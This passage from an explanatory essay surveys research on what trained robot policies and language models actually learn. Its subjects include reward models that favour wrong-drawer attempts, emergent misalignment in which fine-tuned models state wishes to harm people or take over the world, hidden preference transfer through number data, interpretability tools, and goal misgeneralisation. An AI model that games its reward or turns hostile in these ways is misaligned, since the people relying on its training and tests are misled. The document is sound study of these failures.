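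Robometer did well on the usual measure but was poor at distinguishing successes from attempts that involved the wrong drawer. It scored a randomly chosen success from the starting policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but in most of those failures the arm achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

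Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty. The best policy then produces each possible attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the attempt's probability under the starting policy and $r(\tau)$ is its reward. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. To see the effect, treat every attempt as if it scored its group's average, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. The formula multiplies the shares of successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4, then rescales them to add up to 100%. Successes go from 17% to 30%,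 wrong-drawer failures go from 14% to 23%, and other failures shrink from 69% to 47%.

The real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows that Robometer could cause the problem just by scoring the wrong drawer well above achieving nothing, even if it scored the right drawer higher still.

This also gives designers a check they can run before training. They let the starting policy make some attempts, label what happened, and see whether an unwanted outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions in advance. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, the check predicted that training on Robometer's score would favour the wrong cube, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%.

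The team also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position, rendered the pictures again and had Robometer score the new pictures instead. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points while successes rose by 14.1. The fix needs a simulator during training, and the experiments cover only two tasks. The check needs less, but someone must first think to label opening the wrong drawer as an outcome.

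A bad reward can also prevent a robot from learning the task at all. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose vision-language model to judge whether a simulated arm had finished an assembly task with a nut. The model often labeled the task complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. As the arm trained on these labels, the number of labeled successes increased, but the arm never completed the task.

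To fix this, the researchers use a few human demonstrations to find a better-worded question for the model. A second model proposes wordings, and the program scores each one by adding the share of unfinished moments the first model judges correctly to 0.01 times the share of finished moments it judges correctly. The second weight is low because false reports of success do so much damage. But this means a wording that makes the model always answer "not finished" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search sometimes got stuck on such wordings, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

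### Lessons in insecure code

Training on an objective that matches exactly what the designer wants can still have unwanted effects, because changing the weights to improve one behaviour may change others that the objective doesn't measure. The best evidence for this comes from language models.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them further on a smaller set of examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

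*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational examples contained the same sort of insecure code, so the code alone couldn't explain the effect.

That second control is less reliable than it first seemed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational examples seemed well behaved under ordinary conditions, but gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when a conversation began with the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model, before fine-tuning, showed no such effect with the same sentence. Someone who tested the fine-tuned models only with ordinary prompts would therefore have missed this change.

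The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending, had each model complete them three times, and used another language model to score the completions from 0 to 10. For a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting. To separate the effect of insecure code from the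 effect of fine-tuning in general, they subtracted the results of the models trained on secure code from those of the models trained on insecure code.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both runs, which used different random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions another study of open models, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. So a designer can't be sure in advance whether narrow training will have this effect.

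Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before its other answers changed. In one run, the largest model had 93% of the coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant change in its other answers. In 5 of the 7 runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This is encouraging, but the earlier copies were "safe" only in the sense that 720 completions revealed no statistically significant difference.

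Other kinds of bad training data may cause more misalignment than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The models answered 168 prompts about other subjects eight times each, and 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad examples make it act more like the villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a component in GPT-4o's activations that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it pushed the model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues,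 2026) reported similar results in four open models. Strengthening individual components made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such components returned misaligned models almost to normal.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, deny that the model switches to an evil character. Before fine-tuning the model on bad examples, they ran those examples and a set of test questions through it and measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers (the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

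These explanations may be partly compatible. Strengthening a villain-like component can cause bad behaviour, but that doesn't show that every set of bad examples works through the same component. One reason to doubt it is that when Li and colleagues took the activation direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. Their own measurement is more useful to a designer who wants a warning before training, but they averaged questions in groups of up to 20, so it predicts general tendencies better than single answers.

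None of these models controlled a robot, but some robot policies, such as $\pi_{0.5}$, are built on web-trained models. Training such a policy to do chores changes weights that also affect its other behaviour, so testing only the chores might miss a side effect.

### Lessons in plain numbers

With insecure code, a careful person could at least look at the examples and see that something was wrong with them. This isn't always possible. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes on a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

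1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw away any reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction about the animal, on these numbers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

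The base rate for mentioning wolves was 8.9%, but one student mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. This measure may miss part of the effect, because the researchers searched for the word "wolf" and some students named wolverines instead.

However, the effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used a common shortcut called LoRA, which keeps the original table of weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

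$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow tables of numbers, the rank $r$ sets how narrow they are, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The 50.4% figure came from rank 32. At rank 2 the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers, and at rank 512 in about 10%. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

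The effect also depended on words that had nothing to do with animals. During fine-tuning, each conversation began with the standard statement that the model was Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed that statement before asking about animals, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. But another student, trained and tested with a statement that it was ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. They found no effect in another open model, Llama 3.1.

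Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That seems right for the open models they studied. But we can't tell whether it also explains the original experiments, where the effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. And engineers use LoRA widely, so the effect could still appear in a real product even if it is an artefact.

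The finding matters for any "parent" system, one that produces the training data for another. Suppose a company has an experienced robot generate practice examples for a new one built from the same starting model. The company could check every example and find nothing objectionable, just as someone could read all 10,000 number sequences without finding any mention of wolves. The teacher's preference affects which numbers it tends to choose, even though no single sequence shows it. When the student learns to make the same choices, the changes to its weights can also give it the preference.

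Nobody fully understands how this happens. Nief and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a model's outputs are entangled, so that making a certain number more likely also makes the word "owl" more likely. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect vanished when training skipped the digits on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Someone with a clean copy of the model might therefore be able to compute which parts of the lessons are suspicious, even though reading the lessons wouldn't reveal them. It also makes sense to test the student directly, but the tester would have to think of asking about wolves and use the right opening statement.

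### Learning after release

An inspection gives evidence about the weights a robot had at the time. If the weights stay fixed, that evidence remains relevant, although a new environment may bring out behaviour the inspector never saw. If the robot keeps learning, it becomes a different system from the one that passed, and this can happen quickly. An inspector who tested Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model after 8 steps would have found nothing significantly wrong, but 32 more steps on the same kind of data made it misaligned.

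The designer of a robot that learns in people's homes doesn't choose the later examples either. If one family always keeps its soup in the same spot, the robot might come to rely on position instead of the label, like one of the networks with two cues. A thousand robots in a thousand homes would end up with a thousand sets of weights, so a designer who inspected one robot would learn only a limited amount about the others. Saving the original weights would let the company undo the changes, but only after somebody noticed a problem.

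A company can avoid much of this by keeping the weights fixed during use. It collects recordings from its robots, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends the same weights to every machine. The robots improve over time, and people may say they learn from experience, but their weights don't change between updates. The company still has to repeat its inspection for every update, since earlier results may not apply to the new weights.

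Recent research robots include both kinds. The policies that Luo and colleagues ran on the real Franka arm had finished training in simulation and didn't learn from the real drawers. In a laboratory experiment, Gumbsch and colleagues had a real arm learn to put a lid on a pot by trial and error, with a vision-language model supplying the reward. If a commercial robot is only said to "learn", a buyer can't tell whether its own weights change during use or whether it receives tested updates.

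The distinction also matters for an ethical problem with fine-tuning "in the wild" that Vallor and Bekey raised in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (2017). Their example was Tesla's autopilot, though they don't specify whether individual cars changed their own weights. Tesla's customers had agreed to the risk, but pedestrians and other drivers had not. Vallor and Bekey raise the same problem about a robot medic that improves its skills on real earthquake victims. They suggest that responsible makers would release a learning system only if its failure rate in controlled tests was markedly lower than the average human's. This is a reasonable minimum, but the tests measure the robot's failure rate before it learns anything further.

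### Whose mistake is it?

Vallor and Bekey argue that, strictly speaking, networks don't make errors. A network may be good at achieving a human goal such as "promote human safety", but it doesn't understand the goal, so it can't err by producing a result that conflicts with it. On this view, if a trained robot opens the wrong drawer, any mistake is a mismatch between what its code and weights do and what its programmers wanted.

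This may no longer be true of every system, since modern robots take instructions in ordinary language and some may represent a goal well enough to be said to understand it. Either way, the failure with Robometer was that a high score didn't reliably mean an open middle drawer. The arm that trained on the score moved in ways that earned a high one, and the learning algorithm did what its programmers wrote.

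Vallor and Bekey also say that good programming, training and testing can keep such gaps to a minimum. Recent experiments give this considerable support. OpenAI's white lines fixed the problem with the hand, the check by Luo and colleagues worked every time they tried it, and stopping early prevented most of the misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein saw. These results, along with the many robots that mostly do their jobs, show that training can produce what designers want, despite the strange failures.

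But these fixes came after people had identified a particular failure and found a way to measure it. Testing can show that the gaps people looked for are small, but that doesn't show that most gaps are small. Vallor and Bekey think it is virtually impossible to ensure that no gaps remain.

A system that rarely fails can still make mistakes that no competent person would. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, yet it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. By the time Vallor and Bekey wrote, more than a dozen American cancer centres were using a version of Watson to suggest treatments. They point out that a doctor can take time to investigate an odd recommendation, whereas a self-driving car may have to act too quickly for anyone to step in.

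## Can the designer tell which categories the robot has formed?

A mistake like "Toronto" can mean that a machine groups things differently than its builders do. If its network is very small, researchers may be able to identify those groups exactly.

### A robot that approached triangles

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, built a robot about 15 centimetres wide that hung from an overhead frame and moved as if it had two wheels. Its camera took pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, but its controller, a small neural network, received only the brightness of three circular patches, each averaged over 25 pixels on a scale of 16 levels. A genetic algorithm chose the size and position of the patches as well as the wiring of the network. Each generation had 30 designs, which took about an hour and a half to test on the real robot.

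In one task the robot had to approach a triangle on a wall and avoid a rectangle. Some robots evolved that could do this. One used only two of the patches, which lined up with one of the triangle's sloping sides. As it turned on the spot, the picture swept across the patches and changed their brightness one after the other. A sloping side and an upright side cross the two patches with different timing, and the triangle's timing was enough to start the robot moving towards it. Someone watching might reasonably conclude that the robot had a category "triangle", when it was responding to the timing of changes in two patches.

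The robot's category was therefore something like "these two spots change in this order during a turn". The robot didn't need to detect corners or count sides, and a leaning plank might have attracted it just as well. The category also depended on the robot's own movement, since a robot that stood still would not have produced the sequence.

People could work this out because they knew what every visual input meant. The evolved design lists each patch's position and size, so a person can mark the patches on the camera picture, follow their brightness as the robot turns, and trace the effect through the network.

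Even in this simple robot, behaviour could depend on things nobody had in mind. Harvey and colleagues found that controllers evolved in daylight worked badly under artificial light at night, and vice versa. Two thin bolts on the robot appeared as dark bars whenever the mirror in front of the camera faced them, and the controller could in principle have used these bars to detect which way it was facing.

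It is also unclear what counts as finding a category. Cliff and Noble, in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, point out that internal representations are hard to identify in evolved vision systems because there is no definition of one that people can apply as a test. A designer can still ask which situations the robot treats alike, and for the triangle robot the answer is fairly clear.

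### One neuron, several concepts

The soup arm's network is harder to read. A designer might hope to find a neuron, a unit that computes one activation, that responds only to baskets. Some neurons do look this specific. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked out which words individual neurons make more likely in PaliGemma, the vision-language model underneath the robot policy $\pi_0$, a predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$. One neuron made "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. Another did the same for the names of stock-photo websites, but also for "uefa" and several word fragments.

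A small example shows why a network might mix concepts like this. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three things. It can give each of them its own combination of activations, which researchers call a direction:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | 1 | 0 |
| Tin | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Table edge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 is now active for all three concepts, and both neurons are active for the tin. If only one of the three is present, the two activations together identify it. But if the tin and the table edge appear together, their activations add up to (−1, 0), the exact opposite of the activations for a basket.

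Such mix-ups are rare if most concepts are absent most of the time, so a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. They call a representation "distributed" when it involves many neurons at once. If the robot's representation of the basket is distributed, a designer can't tell from any single neuron whether the basket is there.

Robot policies also seem to have spare copies of their concepts. Grant and colleagues removed individual components that they had linked to a concept, such as an object or a type of movement, and ran the robot on a task. Depending on the policy, the removal made no difference to success in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations.

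### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have two main tools for separating mixed concepts. A probe is a simple model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. To build one for "the basket is on the left", a researcher records the activations in many scenes, labels each scene, and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. If the probe also works on new scenes, the activations contain information about where the basket is.

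This doesn't mean that the robot uses the information. A researcher can check by deleting the direction $w$ from the activations and running the robot again. When Grant and colleagues did this with probes that predicted the arm's movements very accurately, the policy failed at its tasks. But a probe can only detect a category that somebody has already thought of, and nobody would have trained one to detect two spots changing in a certain order.

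A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few components from a large learned set, in the hope that each component has one meaning. The version that Grant and colleagues used computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W^{\top}z + b$$

$z$ has four or eight times as many entries as $h$, and TopK sets all but the 64 largest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from those 64. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would have three components, one for each row of the table.

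Someone then has to decide what each component means. With a language model, people can read the passages that activate a component most strongly, but a robot policy outputs movements. Grant and colleagues compared how active each component was in tasks that involved a concept and tasks that didn't, and arrived at 79 named concepts across five policies. They acknowledge that some of these components represent general movements instead. The two are easy to confuse because tasks that involve a bowl also tend to share the movements for picking up bowls.

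In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) start from the robot's behaviour. Their program finds key moments in the arm's path, such as the end of a reach, by choosing the fewest points that describe the path well when joined by straight lines. It groups similar moments together and looks for components that spike, switch on or switch off at those times. The researchers then change a component while the robot is working to see whether that affects what the robot does.

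In OpenVLA, changing a single component could measurably reduce success. Such changes did almost nothing in the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$. In the part that produces movements, they made performance collapse whichever scoring method had picked the component, so the collapse is little evidence that the component was named correctly. The method can also miss differences that matter for categories, because the program finds no new key moment if the robot picks up a different object without changing its path.

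### An accurate copy that breaks the robot

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the variance in the activations its reconstruction keeps, but a reconstruction can score well on this measure and still make the robot fail. $\pi_{0.5}$ computes 50 movements at a time, and the part that produces them has a separate set of activations for each. Grant and colleagues averaged the 50 sets, applied the autoencoder to the average, and used that one reconstruction in all 50 places. It kept over 95% of the variance by the usual measure, but average task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. When they reconstructed the 50 sets separately, success was 81.3%.

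Averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. These differences may account for little of the variance, but the arm can't work without them.

Averaging is not always the wrong choice, since one policy, X-VLA, did better with the averaged version (80% against 51%). The damage also depended on replacing all the original activations. In brief tests on three other policies, the team kept the originals and added only the autoencoder's changes, and the policies regained most or all of their lost success. The team did not report this test for $\pi_{0.5}$.

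Jin and colleagues found that even reconstructions without averaging can make a robot fail. In the middle of OpenVLA, a reconstruction that kept 99.9% of the variance reduced success from 68% to zero. At the last layer, success was 34.8%. The same method left $\pi_{0.5}$ with at least 95% success at every layer they tried.

They attribute the difference to how the policies produce movements. OpenVLA chooses each of seven numbers from 256 fixed levels, so a small error can push a number to the wrong level. The arm usually stalled, and it stayed stalled because its input didn't change while it was still. A designer who wants to rely on an autoencoder should therefore first run the robot with the reconstruction in place.

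### Replaying one task during another

Neither tool can easily show whether the soup arm learned to recognise the basket or only its usual place, because the basket was always there during training. In a study first posted in March 2026, Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using activation injection, which replaces a network's activations with those recorded in another situation.

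They record the policy while it successfully performs task A. Then they give it another scene and another instruction, task B, and at each moment overwrite some of its activations with the recorded ones:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

Here $H_t^{(\ell)}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at time $t$. The rest of the network runs as usual. In their main test of $\pi_{0.5}$, the team overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in the part that produces movements. They reasoned that if those activations represented a concept such as "pick up the cup", the robot could apply it to the objects now in front of it, but if they represented a path to a location, the arm would repeat its old path.

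To measure the result, the researchers compared each movement $a_t$ with the movements from ordinary runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{B})$$

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a positive $\Delta_t$ means that the arm moved more like it had in task A. They called this an override and excluded near-ties, where the difference was 0.05 or less.

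| Policy | Episodes | Override, without near-ties | Override, with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is very strong, and the arm completed task B in only 2.6% of those episodes. The other models' results are harder to compare. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses the arm's velocity instead of the policy's commands, and by that measure GR00T almost never followed the old task. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two experiments. Injecting into the part that produces movements gave 78.6%, while injecting into the vision-language part gave 25.6% and tended to make the arm stall.

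The team repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, using $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on 335 human demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary attempts. When the team told it to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected activations from stacking blocks, it went for the blocks in all 26 attempts. When they told it to stack blocks but injected activations from the toy task, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 attempts, and the failures began with an unsuccessful grasp of the toy. Without injection, it never did the other task. Injecting random activations of the same size produced the other task in 1 of 48 attempts.

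The team then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and opened it at the recorded release point, even when it was holding nothing. If another block was at the old position, the arm picked up that one. When the team swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order.

### Was the arm only repeating its commands?

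Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn "motor programs" tied to coordinates in the workspace. The injection results are weaker evidence for this than the numbers make them seem, because the overwritten layers are so close to the motor output.

$\pi_{0.5}$ produces a movement by starting with random numbers, $\epsilon$, and adding corrections computed by the network. If $C_A$ is the total correction during the recorded run, the recorded movement was $a_A = \epsilon_A + C_A$. During the replay, the last two layers contain the old activations, so the network produces $C_A$ again whatever the camera sees. The new movement is therefore

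$$x = \epsilon_B + C_A = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

The last expression does not depend on scene B. The team reports this formula as a technical warning, and confirmed in simulation that reusing the original random numbers exactly reproduces the original movement. They also reused those numbers on the real arm, so its 50 grasps at the old position are much like a playback of recorded motor commands. Even a robot with a perfect category for "block, wherever it is" would have missed the block.

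The control with random activations doesn't remove this problem. It shows that the content of the recorded activations matters, but the same would be true of a list of motor commands. The override measure is also fairly loose. When the researchers injected the recorded steps in shuffled order, about 70% to 87% of episodes still counted as overrides, even though shuffled steps hardly amount to a plan for the task.

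The most informative observation on the real arm is that, given the ordinary instruction and no injected activations, the policy went to the displaced object. Grant and colleagues correctly use this to show that the injected activations caused the fixation on coordinates. It also suggests that somewhere before the last two layers, this policy used what it saw to locate the object.

### Moving the object instead

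The objection about late layers doesn't apply when someone moves an object and leaves the network alone. This was true of the soup arm, since nobody had injected anything when it put the tin on the floor. Grant and colleagues don't say how many times they tried it, so we can't tell from this case how often this happens.

A larger test by Zhou and colleagues, LIBERO-PRO (2025), changes the positions of objects in LIBERO's tasks. According to Grant and colleagues, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 92–98% to 8–38%, and the rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the policies depended heavily on where objects had been during training.

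Failure at a task is weak evidence about a robot's categories. A robot might recognise a basket in a new place and still fail because it has never practised the reach. To tell the difference, the designer has to look at where the arm went. If the arm lowers the soup smoothly onto the spot where the basket used to be, the robot has probably learned the spot. If it reaches for the basket and knocks it over, the problem is probably something else, such as the unpractised reach.

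Other observations of intact policies suggest that position matters. In one simulated task, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed with all 25 starting layouts in one run but succeeded with 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in neighbouring runs. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 23 of the 25 layouts that $\pi_{0.5}$ had failed, so they weren't impossible. In another test, Grant and colleagues changed the name of the object in the instruction but not the scene. Across 220 attempts in one set of tasks, they found no significant relation between the name and where the arm ended up.

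Still, the real UR10e arm went to objects that had moved. The household robot that Black and colleagues trained also cleaned rooms in homes it had never been in, which it could hardly have done by returning to memorised positions. The reliance on fixed positions may come more from the narrow training in LIBERO than from vision-language-action models in general. Reducing the number of demonstrations didn't change the injection result, but Grant and colleagues predict that more varied demonstrations would.

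They also don't establish what sort of position the policies learn. It could be a point in the workspace or a point relative to other things in the scene, such as the edge of the table. Moving everything together would distinguish the two possibilities, but they didn't try it.

### An instruction the robot may not need

The robot also receives the word "basket", so its category may come from language. Grant and colleagues found that a probe could identify, with over 99% accuracy, what kind of prompt each policy had received, such as a correct instruction, an empty one or a prohibition. The information had therefore reached the later layers. This doesn't show that the policies understood their instructions, because recognising an empty prompt requires much less than knowing what a basket is.

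The team then removed the instruction and counted how often each policy still did the intended task. They used two sets of tasks. In the "object" set, the scene generally makes the task clear. In the "goal" set, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

| Policy | Object tasks: instruction → none | Goal tasks: instruction → none |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
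| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | not reported |

Vision often replaced language, but not in every policy. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction when the picture was enough to identify the task. SmolVLA failed completely without an instruction, although a version trained on a different set of simulated tasks kept most of its success on the easy tasks. When the researchers told $\pi_{0.5}$ *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

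In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) made smaller changes to the wording. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction for each, for example by using a synonym, naming an absent object, or swapping "left" for "right". Then they copied activations from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one, one layer at a time, and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed.

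Reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects in both $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. Naming an object absent from the scene had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as replacing the correct noun with a synonym. A policy that treats "the mug" and an absent object almost alike may have a very broad category for nouns, or it may be getting the object from the picture. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never ran the robot.

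It also gives another warning about tools. Copying activations for every layer is slow, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}})^{\top}\,\nabla M$$

$M$ is the error in the predicted movement, and its gradient $\nabla M$ comes from the altered run. The formula assumes that the error changes along a straight line. For example, if $M = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the formula gives a change of 4, but the real change is 8. The estimates correlated strongly with the exact results for GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all for $\pi_{0.5}$ (0.09). The finding that $\pi_{0.5}$ is more sensitive to verbs than to nouns came from this approximation, so it needs an exact test before anyone relies on it.

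### Changing the robot from inside

Another way to test a supposed category is to activate it and see whether the robot behaves accordingly. Activating it near the start of the network can provide better evidence than doing so near the end, because later layers still have to compute the movement from the live image.

Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added one direction to the activations in an early layer of the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$. They had calculated this direction from runs with the real instruction. The simulated arm then did the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 when given the real instruction and 12 when given only the filler. Random directions gave 6 successes, and directions for other tasks gave 2.

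Similar edits worked in three other policies but failed in OpenVLA-OFT. This is good evidence that the policy used the direction to determine which task to do. It doesn't show that the direction represented "basket" in general, because the team calculated and tested it in the same scenes.

Häon and colleagues steered the speed and height of a robot's movements rather than its choice of task. They grouped neurons by the words they were most associated with, such as words related to "slow", and held each neuron in a group at a chosen activation value while the policy ran. In simulation, "fast" groups made the arm controlled by OpenVLA move about 28% further on average than "slow" groups did.

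They also tried this with a version of $\pi_0$ for a real UR5 arm. Its demonstrations included high, low, fast and slow movements, but the instructions didn't mention these differences. In ten attempts at carrying a toy penguin to a basket, activating the "low" group of neurons produced the lowest paths. In a second task, the "slow" group produced the smallest movements, but the arm didn't carry them out. It followed the unsteered policy while the researchers calculated what the steered one would do. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than activating the neurons. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference, perhaps because the normal movement was already high and fast.

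Other teams have steered which object a robot chooses. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoder components to influence which object a real arm running $\pi_{0.5}$ chose when given no instruction. Buurmeijer and colleagues used simpler linear tools on the same type of hardware to change both the grasp and the chosen object. Jin and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues also sorted components into general and memorised ones. A policy may therefore contain some components that apply to new situations and others that mostly reproduce particular demonstrations, and a designer who finds a component for "basket" would need to know which kind it is.

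A designer may steer a robot successfully and still be unsure what a category means. Häon and colleagues note that a group of neurons related to "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which would look the same to someone measuring only speed. They also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so one related to "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

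## Can the designer tell the robot's goal by watching it?

If the parts of a network are this hard to interpret, a designer may prefer to watch what the robot does. People often judge each other's goals this way, and designers have the advantage of being able to test the same robot in as many situations as they like. The best-known experiment on how this method can fail used a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

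CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it from the screen image by trial and error. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The networks trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

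The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent (the system that chooses the character's moves) still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Unlike Robometer's scores for the drawer, the reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, running to the right brought the same reward.

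When the researchers randomised the coin's position in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. This is probably because an agent that runs to the right already does almost perfectly in the other 98%, so most of its room to improve is in the few levels where that strategy fails. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins anywhere in the level.

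The amount of variety needed differs from case to case, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it too ignored cheese elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably held cheese.

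### What a single run can show

Suppose a designer thinks an agent's goal is either "get the coin" or "get to the right-hand end", and considers the two equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update on evidence, multiplies the odds by how much more probable the observed run is under one goal than under the other:

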